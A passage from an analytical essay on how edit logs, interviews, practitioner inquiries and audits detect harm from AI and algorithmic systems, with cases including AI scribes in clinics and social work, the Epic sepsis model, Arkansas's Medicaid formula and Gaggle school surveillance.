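The amount of editing was a poor guide to errors. Correcting a dangerous dose may mean changing a single digit. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, the most of any specialty with data, yet they reported no error scores above 0 in the 26 drafts they assessed. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that doctors also rewrite drafts to support billing, protect themselves legally and follow the conventions of their specialty.

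Looking at what each edit changed would be more useful. If a doctor deletes a sentence that has no basis in the recording, the sentence was probably invented, and the vendor could record it as an invention without any extra work from the doctor. In the formula, this could bring r close to 1 while leaving s unchanged.

Sorting edits in this way requires care. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to label clinicians' edits to AI-drafted hospital discharge summaries. The model's prompt includes a warning that edits may be purely stylistic, add information that the patient's notes do not support, or introduce errors.

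Pooled edits can also reveal patterns that no single doctor could establish. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when doctors replaced part of an AI draft, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Some drafts may therefore sound more certain than the doctor was. This tendency differed between vendors, although the study did not adjust for differences between the vendors' patients.

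Edit logs also have gaps. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified four clinicians, 1.9% of those it studied, who accepted drafts with almost no changes. Their logs would look the same whether the drafts were excellent or the clinicians had not read them. At Oxford, staff had to paste the scribe's drafts into other software, so the vendor might never receive later corrections. The Davis vendor could supply its measure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes because of technical problems.

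### Omissions that leave no trace

A vendor that keeps recordings could have a language model compare each draft with what people said, without waiting for doctors to make corrections. Fox and colleagues' audit cost about $530 for 565 notes. At that price, checking all 50,123 encounters in Dai and colleagues' study would cost about $47,000. The vendor would also need permission to use the recordings for this.

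Such checks work much better for inventions than for omissions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same team made pairs of notes identical except for one error and tested whether a model acting as a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would succeed half the time. Eight judge designs succeeded 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% when it was an omission.

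The judges improved when the team gave them a more structured task. One method first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks the note for each of them. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete ones. If 180 of every 1,000 notes lacked something important, as in the doctors' ratings at Davis, the method would find 44 of them, miss 136 and raise 22 false alarms. A single prompt that combined the two steps caught more omissions, 36.9%, but wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The team measured these rates using omissions it had planted. The settings did not work on the products' own notes without recalibration.

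Doctors' edits could reveal some of the omissions that these checks miss. If a doctor adds a drug allergy that the patient mentioned in the recording, the vendor can tell that the scribe left it out. But if the doctor forgets the allergy too, there is no edit. An omission is especially easy to overlook when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. Both structured methods missed omissions of this kind, and a doctor who sees the allergy in the patient's history may not notice that it is missing from the treatment plan.

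Some facts are not in the recording. A doctor may look at a rash without describing it aloud, or read the label on a bottle that the patient holds up. In a simulation that Fox and colleagues cite, giving a scribe video as well as sound removed almost all omissions from patients' medication histories. With sound alone, only someone who was in the room could know that the rash was missing from the draft. If the doctor added it, the vendor's log would contain a new sentence with no basis in the recording, and the vendor could not tell from the log whether the doctor had corrected an omission or made a mistake.

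## Interviews and observation in social work, clinics and classrooms

Edit logs can show that a practitioner changed a draft, but they seldom show why or what was happening in the room, so researchers interview practitioners or watch them work. Most of these studies are led by researchers, even when they quote practitioners at length.

### What social workers said about AI scribes

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, published *Scribe and Prejudice* in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who used AI scribes. They also interviewed managers who buy and evaluate the tools, and experts from industry and universities. The researchers set the questions, which the institute listed in *Transcribing trust* at the start of the project. They asked why councils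 were adopting the tools, what councils counted as success, and whether social workers had changed how they worked to suit the scribe.

In Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one social worker said a draft had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had not mentioned suicide. The social worker caught the error before it reached the case file. Others reported wrong names and "gibberish". One had seen children's files that contained wrong names or someone talking about their cat because nobody had proofread the drafts properly.

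Some drafts got the emphasis or tone wrong. At a webinar held on the day the report came out, Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, gave the example of a draft about the weather or a family's pets, when the social worker wanted it to record that the parents' arguments were distressing their child (transcript in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*). Another social worker called the scribe's way of referring to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. A vendor that compared these drafts with the recordings might find nothing wrong, because details such as the weather could be accurate.

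Most of the social workers were enthusiastic all the same. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. One could see four times as many people a month. Several could now leave work on time, and one no longer turned on a laptop at weekends. Neurodivergent staff found the tools especially helpful. Many said they listened better when they did not have to take notes. Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, accepts in *Scribe and prejudice?* that a scribe used responsibly might produce records as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better.

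When the institute asked about errors, vendors and councils both said that a social worker checks every draft. In practice, some social workers went through drafts line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes, then pasted the text into the council's system.

According to Bruff, none of the interviewees said that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen errors in their colleagues' records. Either the people who agreed to an interview check more carefully than most, or some of them were overconfident. A survey that asked staff only about their own work might have found no problem.

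Most of the councils' own evaluations measured efficiency, so they were unlikely to settle the matter. One manager wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker said team discussions were more often about "How much time has it saved you?" than about quality. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the report's description of current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch". Some councils with more resources, however, had looked at several measures and involved people with experience of care.

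Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, took a more careful approach to its rollout. Its director of social work, Stephen Morgan, told the same webinar that a pilot of a scribe called Magic Notes had saved staff up to nine hours a week and that records had become more detailed and accurate. Line managers check that each record is personal to the child and does not read as if AI had written it. This check should catch stock phrases, but it is less likely to catch invented details that read well, because the manager was not at the visit.

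### Why 39 interviews cannot give an error rate

The account of invented suicidal thoughts is good evidence that this error happens, because the social worker had been in the conversation, had read the draft and had no obvious reason to make the story up. To work out how often it happens, the institute would also have needed to know how many drafts the interviewees had read, how many errors they had missed or forgotten, and whether any of them were describing the same file.

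Interviews are still an efficient way to learn which errors exist, because each person can draw on months of work. Suppose researchers interview 39 randomly chosen users, and anyone who has seen a particular error mentions it. If 5% of users have seen it, the chance that at least one interviewee mentions it is 1 − 0.95³⁹, or about 86%. If only 1% have, the chance falls to 32%. If nobody mentions the error, then by the rule of three, nearly 8% of users could still have seen it.

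Real interviewees are not a random sample and don't all look for the same problems. CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation concerned with legal rights in social care, notes in its summary of the study that some interviewees saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main risk was forgetting to press record. The number of people who mention an error therefore depends partly on how worried they already were. Interviews are also unlikely to reveal a slight gender bias in summaries, which Parker says might be harder to spot than a false statement.

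### Problems that start outside the software

Some of the harms social workers described came from the recording itself rather than from errors in the draft. Children who had been through police interviews were uncomfortable with a recording device in the room. Staff in adult services said they would not use a scribe with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because it would distress them. When a social worker leaves the scribe off, the vendor receives no data about the visit, so its logs overrepresent clients who tolerate being recorded.

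Recording can also change a conversation that goes ahead. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues had four South Korean social workers try an AI scribe for two weeks in home care for older people. The social workers found and corrected its errors, and it picked up information they had missed. But both they and their clients spoke differently because they expected to be recorded. The social workers also began to weigh their own observations against the recording, which they had come to treat as a kind of authority. A trial this small and short cannot show whether these changes would last. But it suggests a harm that comparing the scribe's draft with the recording would not reveal, because the two could match perfectly even if the client had held something back.

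An older example comes from clinics in Thailand, where nurses used a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Emma Beede and colleagues observed the clinics and published their findings in 2020 as *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Some clinics had no properly darkened room, so the photographs came out poorly and the system rejected them as ungradable. Under the study's rules, nurses then had to refer the patient to a specialist, sometimes far away, even if they could see no sign of disease. The team later changed the rules so that eye specialists looked at the rejected photographs first.

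Google could have counted the rejected photographs without visiting a clinic. A high count would have shown that something was wrong, but not that the room was too bright or what a referral meant for a patient who had to miss work and pay for the journey.

### Disagreement and workarounds in public services

Decision records from the Allegheny child-abuse hotline did not show why workers departed from a risk score. Anna Kawakami and other researchers observed and interviewed the workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) returns to that fieldwork. The workers' training and the law require them to judge whether a child is at immediate risk, while the tool predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. A worker could therefore believe a score and still disregard it.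 In the county's data, that decision would look the same as one made by a worker who thought the score was wrong.

Workers' agreement with the tool was also ambiguous. The agency expected them not to disagree with it "too often", and they feared for their jobs if they did. They sometimes went along with scores they doubted and saved their disagreements for the cases that mattered most to them. If the county had treated agreement as trust, it would have misread some of these decisions.

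Workers complained about particular scores. One said that replies to staff feedback forms tended to explain "why the score is actually right". If that was typical, better reporting would not have helped, because the county already had the reports.

The interviews cannot show how often this pressure changed a decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when a software fault produced wrong scores, workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, so the pressure to agree can't have been overwhelming, at least in the tool's early years.

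An algorithm in a US county's housing programme can harm people because they are missing from its data. It ranks homeless people for housing by estimating how likely each person is, over the next 12 months if they stay homeless, to make more than four emergency-room visits, to have a publicly funded stay in a mental health hospital, and to go to jail. After the algorithm had been in use for more than three years, representatives of the local homeless community approached researchers about its failures.

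In the project that followed, described in *AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), two co-authors with close ties to local services collected 45 accounts of how the algorithm had harmed someone. The team sorted the accounts into seven kinds of failure and turned each kind into a short comic strip about an invented person. The invented characters protected the people in the original accounts, and the comic format helped participants who had difficulty reading. The researchers then showed the strips to 22 people: 11 who had experienced homelessness, eight frontline workers or service providers, and three policy advocates.

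One strip was about Charlie, who avoids mental health services after being mistreated in an institution and so gets a low score. A frontline worker said there were "lots" of Charlies. A participant who had been homeless said many people stay away from emergency rooms because of the cost. Another participant had come from a different county, so the local database had no history for him. People in any of these situations could be in great need and still have few hospital records, and the county could not tell from the same database that it had scored them too low. One service provider suggested adding records from street medical teams, which treat people who don't trust hospitals.

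The workers had also found ways around the algorithm. One would talk through a person's life first instead of asking directly whether they were a victim of domestic violence, because people who say no at the start may later describe abuse. Others brought scores they doubted to the county's regular case conferences. A small group wrote its own assessment form. One worker who could not explain why an applicant had not qualified would say that too many people were waiting. This is kinder than a bare refusal, but an applicant who blames the queue has no reason to complain about the algorithm.

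The workshops reveal little about how common each failure is. The 45 accounts came through personal contacts, and participants saw the comic strips before discussing their own experience, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have missed other failures. Local people prompted the project and helped design it, so it comes closer to shared leadership than most projects, although most participants only responded to material that others had prepared.

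### Teachers' accounts compared with classroom logs

Two studies of Colleague AI, a classroom platform, used usage logs as well as teachers' accounts. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seven-week pilot in Washington State in spring 2025. Twenty-one secondary teachers planned lessons with the platform, used it with more than 600 pupils and gave weekly feedback, which the vendor used to change the product. The researchers set the research questions and did not observe lessons directly. Four of the nine authors worked for the vendor.

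Many teachers thought the AI's scores were unreliable, although automated grading looked successful in the logs because the AI had graded 92% of submitted work in the median classroom. The AI sometimes used different point scales for different pupils' work, or took off points for things the task had not asked for. Teachers often ignored or adjusted the scores. Pupils also noticed the problem, especially when a low grade came with positive comments.

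Teachers had a higher opinion of the written feedback, and many used it as a first draft of their own. Only 13 teachers answered a survey about it, of whom 57% said it was clear and useful and 18% (two or three people) said it was incorrect or misleading. Teachers also said that long comments discouraged some pupils, particularly younger ones. A log might record that a pupil received 300 words of feedback and made no changes, but not whether the pupil was satisfied, bored or overwhelmed.

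The logs were also hard to interpret without knowing what the teacher had asked for. In one class, two-thirds of the pupils submitted the same work more than once, compared with an average of 9%, because the teacher had told them to hand in a first draft and revise it using the AI's comments. Someone with only the logs could have concluded that the pupils were unusually keen, or that the software kept losing their work.

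The platform's reports on individual pupils were more worrying. Several teachers said they were least accurate for curious pupils who spent their time testing what the AI could do. The AI tended to describe such pupils as less engaged and in need of extra help. The teachers could see the mistake because they knew the pupils, but someone at the company reading the same reports would have had no reason to doubt them.

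Researchers could also learn things from the logs that teachers would have struggled to establish. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,479 conversations between pupils and the platform from the same spring. They used a language model, with human validation, to compare the level of thinking in each conversation with the level the teacher had aimed for. Fewer than 1% of the conversations went substantially off track, so a teacher walking around the room would mostly have seen pupils on task. But 38% fell short of the intended level, and the share was close to half when the teacher had aimed for the second-highest of four levels.

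Teachers in the pilot found that conversations worked better with an explicit end point, such as a short piece of work to produce. In the log study, the gap between the intended and actual levels was 0.22 of a level smaller when the teacher's instructions included an end point. Teachers who set clear end points may also have written better tasks in other ways, so the end point may not explain the whole difference. A randomised comparison of the same task with and without an end point could settle how much it contributes.

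### Do organisations discount what these workers know?

Kawakami and colleagues argue that AI tools keep failing in social work, home care and school teaching because organisations undervalue the expertise of the people who do these jobs. In the United States, most of these workers are women, and their pay and status are low. Managers and developers misunderstand the work, so they leave workers out of the design and judge the tool by measures that favour it. The workers then have to use the tool and get the blame when it performs poorly. This lowers their standing further and makes it less likely that anyone will consult them about the next tool. Kawakami and colleagues call this cycle an "AI failure loop".

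Their evidence comes from published research and from their own fieldwork in the three occupations. In Allegheny, the tool's creators built the model before asking workers for their views, and then used narrow surveys that mainly checked whether workers had understood a short training session. In home care, a 2022 review found only nine studies of technology meant to support care aides. In seven of them, aides were just one of several groups of intended users, and none measured long-term effects on aides. In education, the authors cite earlier writers who describe a habit of blaming teachers when classroom technology goes unused.

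This is good evidence that developers often leave these workers out, but weaker evidence that low status is the reason. Kawakami and colleagues report that developers also spent decades and millions of dollars on decision tools for doctors without consulting them, and that doctors ignored the tools. The argument therefore depends on their view that developers had to start studying what doctors needed because doctors could refuse the tools, whereas social workers could not. This is plausible, and it fits the growing number of papers on doctors' needs. But spending on AI for doctors was also growing, and would probably have produced more research anyway.

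The choice of cases is another weakness. The authors picked occupations they had already worked with, noticed a common pattern and then searched the literature for more on it. This is a reasonable way to develop an explanation but not to test it, because they did not search equally hard for low-status workers whose tools succeeded, or for failures that ended the loop. They do mention that critical research helped end the loop in two cases. Some US states stopped using child-welfare algorithms similar to Allegheny's, and Denmark cancelled one during development.

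AI scribes only partly fit the argument. Social workers carry full responsibility for errors in software they did not build, which is largely consistent with it. But many of them like the tools, and Parker says they have a lot of freedom over when to use them. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff and let them choose whether to use the scribe, and about 300 now use it regularly. The Colleague AI pilot is also a partial exception because the vendor changed its product in response to teachers' complaints. However, those teachers were paid to take part in a study set up to collect their feedback.

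Earlier evidence from medicine seems to support the argument, though the outcomes may differ because the medical errors were easier to check. When doctors complained about Hyperscribe, its vendor traced the errors and changed the product within months, while the Allegheny worker who complained about a score was told why it was right. Anyone with the recording can confirm that a scribe attributed a father's illness to his daughter. It is much harder to prove that a prediction about a family is wrong, so the county might have dismissed a doctor's complaint too.

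A fairer test would follow complaints about one product from staff of different status. In a hospital where doctors, nurses and social workers all use the same scribe, researchers could measure how long each report of the same kind of error took to lead to an investigation or a fix. If the hospital or the vendor took longer to act on social workers' reports than on doctors' reports of equally serious errors, that would be direct evidence that it discounted the social workers' reports. Interviews with the people who handled the reports could then help explain why.

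## Investigations led by practitioners, and how far to trust them

In most of those interview studies, researchers chose the questions. A few other investigations were started by people who worked with an AI system or lived with its decisions, and who looked for the evidence themselves. Clinicians at an American hospital tested a sepsis alarm, disabled people in Arkansas and their lawyer analyzed a formula for home care, and school pupils in Kansas challenged software that scanned their files. Only the hospital study was strictly practitioner-led, because the other two came from people affected by the systems. No nurses or social workers set the question in any of the three, although two nurses helped write the hospital study. Inquiries led by nurses or social workers may still exist outside these cases.

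### A sepsis alarm tested by the hospital that used it

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize it early. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that calculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it is high.

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital, was one of the hospitals that used the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the university published a test of the model on the hospital's records of 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Singh is a doctor, and the team included other doctors, the two nurses and several analysts.

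With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, but only 843 of those (about 12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Such a model is often judged by the chance that it scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Random scoring would give 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the Michigan team found 63%.

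Singh attributed the gap to definitions. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. This method counts it as a success when the model flags patients whom doctors have already identified. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to the government's and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital supports this explanation. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model looked accurate when researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis.

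More data labelled in the same way would not have exposed the problem to Epic. The US Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the model, and no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

Epic objected that the team had not calibrated the model for Michigan's patients, had used a different definition of sepsis and had overlooked two published studies. The calibration complaint is a reasonable defence of the model but a weaker defence of the advertised figures, since many hospitals install such tools without testing them locally. In the model's favour, it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly, and an alert could have helped them. These were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, not 7% of those whose antibiotics were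 late, as Pew describes them.

Michigan's result did not apply equally everywhere. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine other hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A large teaching hospital like Michigan's may therefore have been one of the harder places to use the model.

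Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company credited doctors from leading healthcare organisations with helping it choose that definition. The new version addressed the Michigan team's main criticism, but its timing does not prove that the criticism prompted the change.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, February 2026). All four used the same definition of sepsis and compared the two versions at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients.

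| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient above another patient | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

At its best site, version 1 performed about as well as Epic had originally advertised, though under a different definition. Anyone relying only on the 2021 study would have underestimated how well it worked there.

Version 2 still needs local checking. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a national threshold would have worked very differently at the two. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition during that gap, and the study excluded them. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of all cases there.

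The study could count only patients who eventually had cultures taken and received antibiotics. A case that both the model and the doctors missed does not appear in the results. Clinicians studying their own hospital's records can therefore correct a vendor's definition and still miss some of the same cases.

By August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2 for live predictions. More than 100 were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan team published its results.

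### Errors in Arkansas's home-care formula

For decades, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or frail person would get through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 the state gave the decision to an algorithm. It would hardly count as AI today, since it sorted people into categories using about 60 of an assessor's answers, and its rules would fit on about 20 printed pages. The lawyer who led the fight against it recalls in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, and that some were left lying in their own waste.

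Most people noticed when they lost hours of help each week, but they could not find out why. One woman with cerebral palsy had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The assessors could not explain the change either, and blamed the computer.

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, had received no complaints about care hours before 2016. Its lawyer Kevin De Liban told legislators that it then heard from about 175 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Even if all 175 had lost hours, they would be only about 4% of those who faced cuts. But their complaints reached one organisation that could see they were alike and had the power to demand answers.

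The state's own complaints channel worked less well. At one point before the court ruled, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. Each appeal dealt with one person's hours, and nobody hearing it could test the software.

De Liban sued the state in federal court on behalf of two recipients, one of them Ethel Jacobs. During questioning, he asked Brant Fries, president of the research group that designed the algorithm, to work out which category Jacobs belonged in. Fries looked over her assessment, and after a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours.

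A software company had installed a version that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, or roughly 1,500 people. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version, though he thought the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. The company did accept responsibility for separately miscoding cerebral palsy, which gave wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

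The federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Central monitoring could easily have detected the errors, because the state and its vendor held every assessment and result. Either could have run a few hundred assessments through the designer's own version of the tool and compared the answers, but nobody did until pressure from recipients and their lawyer forced it.

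In May 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the formula (Associated Press, 2018). He ruled that the state had given too little public notice, not that the calculations were wrong. The replacement system judged 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to the second part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, and many lost it before they could appeal. The state settled a lawsuit over those cuts for $460,000 (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023).

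### Student journalists and the Gaggle alerts

Gaggle is an American company whose software scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, drug use and nudity. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using the software in November 2023. Four final-year pupils on a high school newspaper, *The Budget*, worried that administrators could read their notes and identify their sources. They spent the next five months reporting on it and arguing with the district.

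The journalists found that Gaggle had flagged art students' photographs as child nudity, including one of a fully clothed girl on a couch, and removed the files. Administrators had told them that teachers' files were exempt, but the software could scan any file that a pupil's account had edited. The Pitch's *'Unapologetically loud'* (2024) describes a test that revealed the most worrying fault. The software could block a pupil's email to a teacher, without telling the pupil, if the email contained a term such as "suicide" or "mental health".

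A pupil who had asked for help and heard nothing might conclude that the teacher did not care. The vendor might well have recorded the same message as a successful detection. The district said it had changed the settings to deal with this.

Gaggle had people check what its software flagged, but its job advertisements offered contractors $10 an hour to review at least 250 items an hour, or about 14 seconds each. At that pace, a contractor who knew nothing about the class could easily mistake a photography assignment for harmful material.

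In April 2024 the district agreed to exempt the journalists but defended the software, saying it had identified 31 imminent threats to pupils' wellbeing among more than 11 million items, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024). The newspaper disclosed that one of the four pupils had worked for it and that its reporter used to write for *The Budget*, so readers had some reason to want an independent check.

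The Associated Press obtained the Lawrence school district's records of alerts from Gaggle. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be "nonissues". Homework caused more than 200 of these false alarms. Vendors don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the public can learn them only if a school tracks them. The Lawrence district had recorded each false alarm, but the public saw no total until reporters asked for the data.

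These counts are not as bad as they sound. If about a third of the alerts deserved attention, the software did better than version 1 of the sepsis model, which was right about one alert in eight at Michigan. But the figures don't show how many pupils in danger produced no alert, or what happened after an alert. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke that Gaggle had flagged, and her mother says she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended. A vendor that counted only correct and incorrect alerts would miss that harm.

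Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, alleging among other things that it never honoured the exemption. The district quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, then took months to answer the pupils' requests for records about the change. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith over the records (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, 2026). The district has to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal costs, and a jury trial on the wider case is due in January 2027 (Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, 2026).

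### What teachers looked for, and what one class could show

Teachers have also described what they would want an investigation to examine. In June 2025, 61 mathematics educators from 22 US states, 50 of them classroom teachers, met for two days at a summit organised by Stanford researchers. After trying out and discussing some AI classroom tools, each wrote their own criteria for judging such tools. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) groups the more than 200 criteria under four themes: practical, equitable, flexible and rigorous.

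Some of the criteria conflict with each other. A tool that personalises work for each pupil may treat pupils unfairly, and one that teachers can adapt to their own lessons may take longer to use. Only 3% of the criteria concerned AI as a possible coach for the teacher. The researchers set the task, but about 20 participants helped plan the event, so it was closer to shared leadership than to an ordinary survey.

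The teachers did not measure any harm. Their criteria are better understood as a list of things to look for. Some, such as fairness between pupils, would be hard to apply in one classroom.

ClassQuest, a quiz tool for computing lessons, shows how little one classroom can establish even when someone collects data. The teacher supplies source material and approves questions, which a language model can draft. Pupils answer, the teacher explains their mistakes, and the pupils try a related question. A Year 10 class used an early version in three sessions of about 35 minutes in May 2026. *From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* (Sun, 2026) reports that 20 of the 24 pupils invited to rate the tool's usefulness did so, giving it an average of 8 out of 10.

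In one session, several pupils wrongly said that "A AND NOT B" was false when A was true and B was false. The teacher drew a truth table, the software gave its own feedback, and pupils then tried "X OR NOT Y" with both X and Y false. Most apparently got it right, but nobody recorded how many, or whether they were the pupils who had been wrong before. The correct answer was "true" both times, so a pupil could have succeeded by repeating the answer the teacher had just given. And because pupils received the truth table and the software's feedback together, we can't tell which helped. Sun acknowledges all of this and does not claim that pupils learned more.

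Sun found the tool's clearest faults by feeding invented results into a later version. In one test, four of 20 imaginary pupils answered correctly, and only those four tried again. The report showed a rise from 20% to 100%, although no pupil had improved. In another, the software suggested that a class of 30 move on after three correct answers from a single pupil. A teacher who trusted either report might skip an explanation that most of the class needed. Nobody knows how often this would happen in real lessons, and the lessons in May could not show it because they used a different version.

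### Which standards should apply

Some of these investigations do not fit the usual academic idea of a good study. Kathryn Herr and Gary Anderson, the education researchers who created the scale of insider and outsider research, helped develop a different set of standards. Marti and Villasante (2009) summarise the five criteria in *Quality in Action Research*, and the table applies them to the pupils' work in Lawrence.

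| Criterion | What it asks | Lawrence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome validity | Did people take action that helped to solve the problem? | Partly. The district changed the email settings and promised the journalists an exemption, but it still monitors pupils. |
| Process validity | Were the methods and the relations with participants sound? | Partly. The pupils tested the email filter themselves, but press accounts do not say how many messages they tried. |
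| Democratic validity | Did everyone with a stake take part? | Weak. Four journalists led the work, and pupils whom an alert had helped may have seen things differently. |
| Catalytic validity | Did participants become better able to understand and change their situation? | Strong. They gave the school board president eight pages of proposals, and later pupils went to court for records. |
| Dialogic validity | Did other people review the work? | Fairly strong. Administrators and lawyers argued over it, and reporters later analysed the district's data. |

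The pupils do quite well by these standards, but the table contains no estimate of how often the software was wrong. A mistaken finding could meet the same standards just as well. If the emails had been blocked because of a typo in the address, the pupils could still have won an exemption, learned a lot and started a lively debate.

Michael Huberman, another education researcher, objected in the 1990s that teacher research must meet ordinary standards of evidence, including consistency and freedom from obvious bias, to count as research. Being close to events gives a teacher information, but it also makes those events harder to see impartially.

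Anderson and Herr (1999), in *The new paradigm wars*, replied that research done inside a workplace needs its own standards. Practitioners study a situation partly to change it, and they remain in it afterwards. Academic standards designed for outsiders do not test whether the people involved had a say, or whether anything improved. If universities apply only those standards, they are likely to dismiss useful knowledge as mere practical experience.

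Anderson and Herr are right that ordinary standards leave something out. The Michigan sepsis study was sound by those standards, but more than 100 organisations were still running the old model four years later. Under outcome validity, that at least counts as a weakness worth discussing. But the criteria for change become a problem when people use them to support a claim of fact. Whether a formula ignored diabetes does not depend on who took part in the investigation. Other writers on action research have made a similar criticism, and suggest choosing criteria to suit each project's purpose.

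Huberman's standard should therefore come first in detecting AI harm. A team that says an AI scribe invents symptoms needs drafts and recordings that someone else can check. If the team also recommends that its employer stop using the scribe, it needs to show that it asked clients and colleagues who might be worse off as a result. The Arkansas finding holds up well under either approach, because the state conceded the error in court and the people who had lost care helped bring the case.

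### Common biases and how to reduce them

People who volunteer for an investigation may differ from those who don't. More than 300 people applied to the mathematics summit. The organisers chose a mixed group, but 74% of participants placed themselves at the two least sceptical points of a five-point scale. Teachers who avoid AI altogether may have had other criteria.

The best remedy is to study every case or a random sample. The Michigan team used all eligible hospital stays, and the Associated Press counted all the alerts in its ten months of data, so neither relied on volunteers. A social work team could sample drafts at random from everyone who uses its scribe and report how many colleagues refused to take part. When some answers are missing, Sun suggests calculating the result under the most extreme possibilities. In the ClassQuest survey, the average would be 6.8 if the four missing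 pupils had all rated the tool 1, and 8.3 if they had all rated it 10, so the class probably did like it.

Bias from prior opposition is harder to remove. The pupils in Lawrence objected to Gaggle on principle before they had much evidence about its accuracy, and Legal Aid was suing the state. Opponents have a motive to keep looking for faults when others would stop, which helps them find faults but also makes them poor judges of how serious those faults are and unlikely to look for benefits. The pupils, for example, did not try to find out what would have happened to the 31 classmates without the software.

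One remedy is to have people with a stake in the tool check it. Fries had every reason to defend his algorithm, so an error that emerged while he was explaining it in court is very convincing. The false alarms in Lawrence are also convincing, because the officials who classified them worked for the district that had bought the software. Investigators can also write down, before they look at the data, what they will count as an error and which results would count in the tool's favour. Wong and Singh criticised version 1 of the sepsis model in 2021, but both co-wrote the 2026 study that found version 2 better on every measure.

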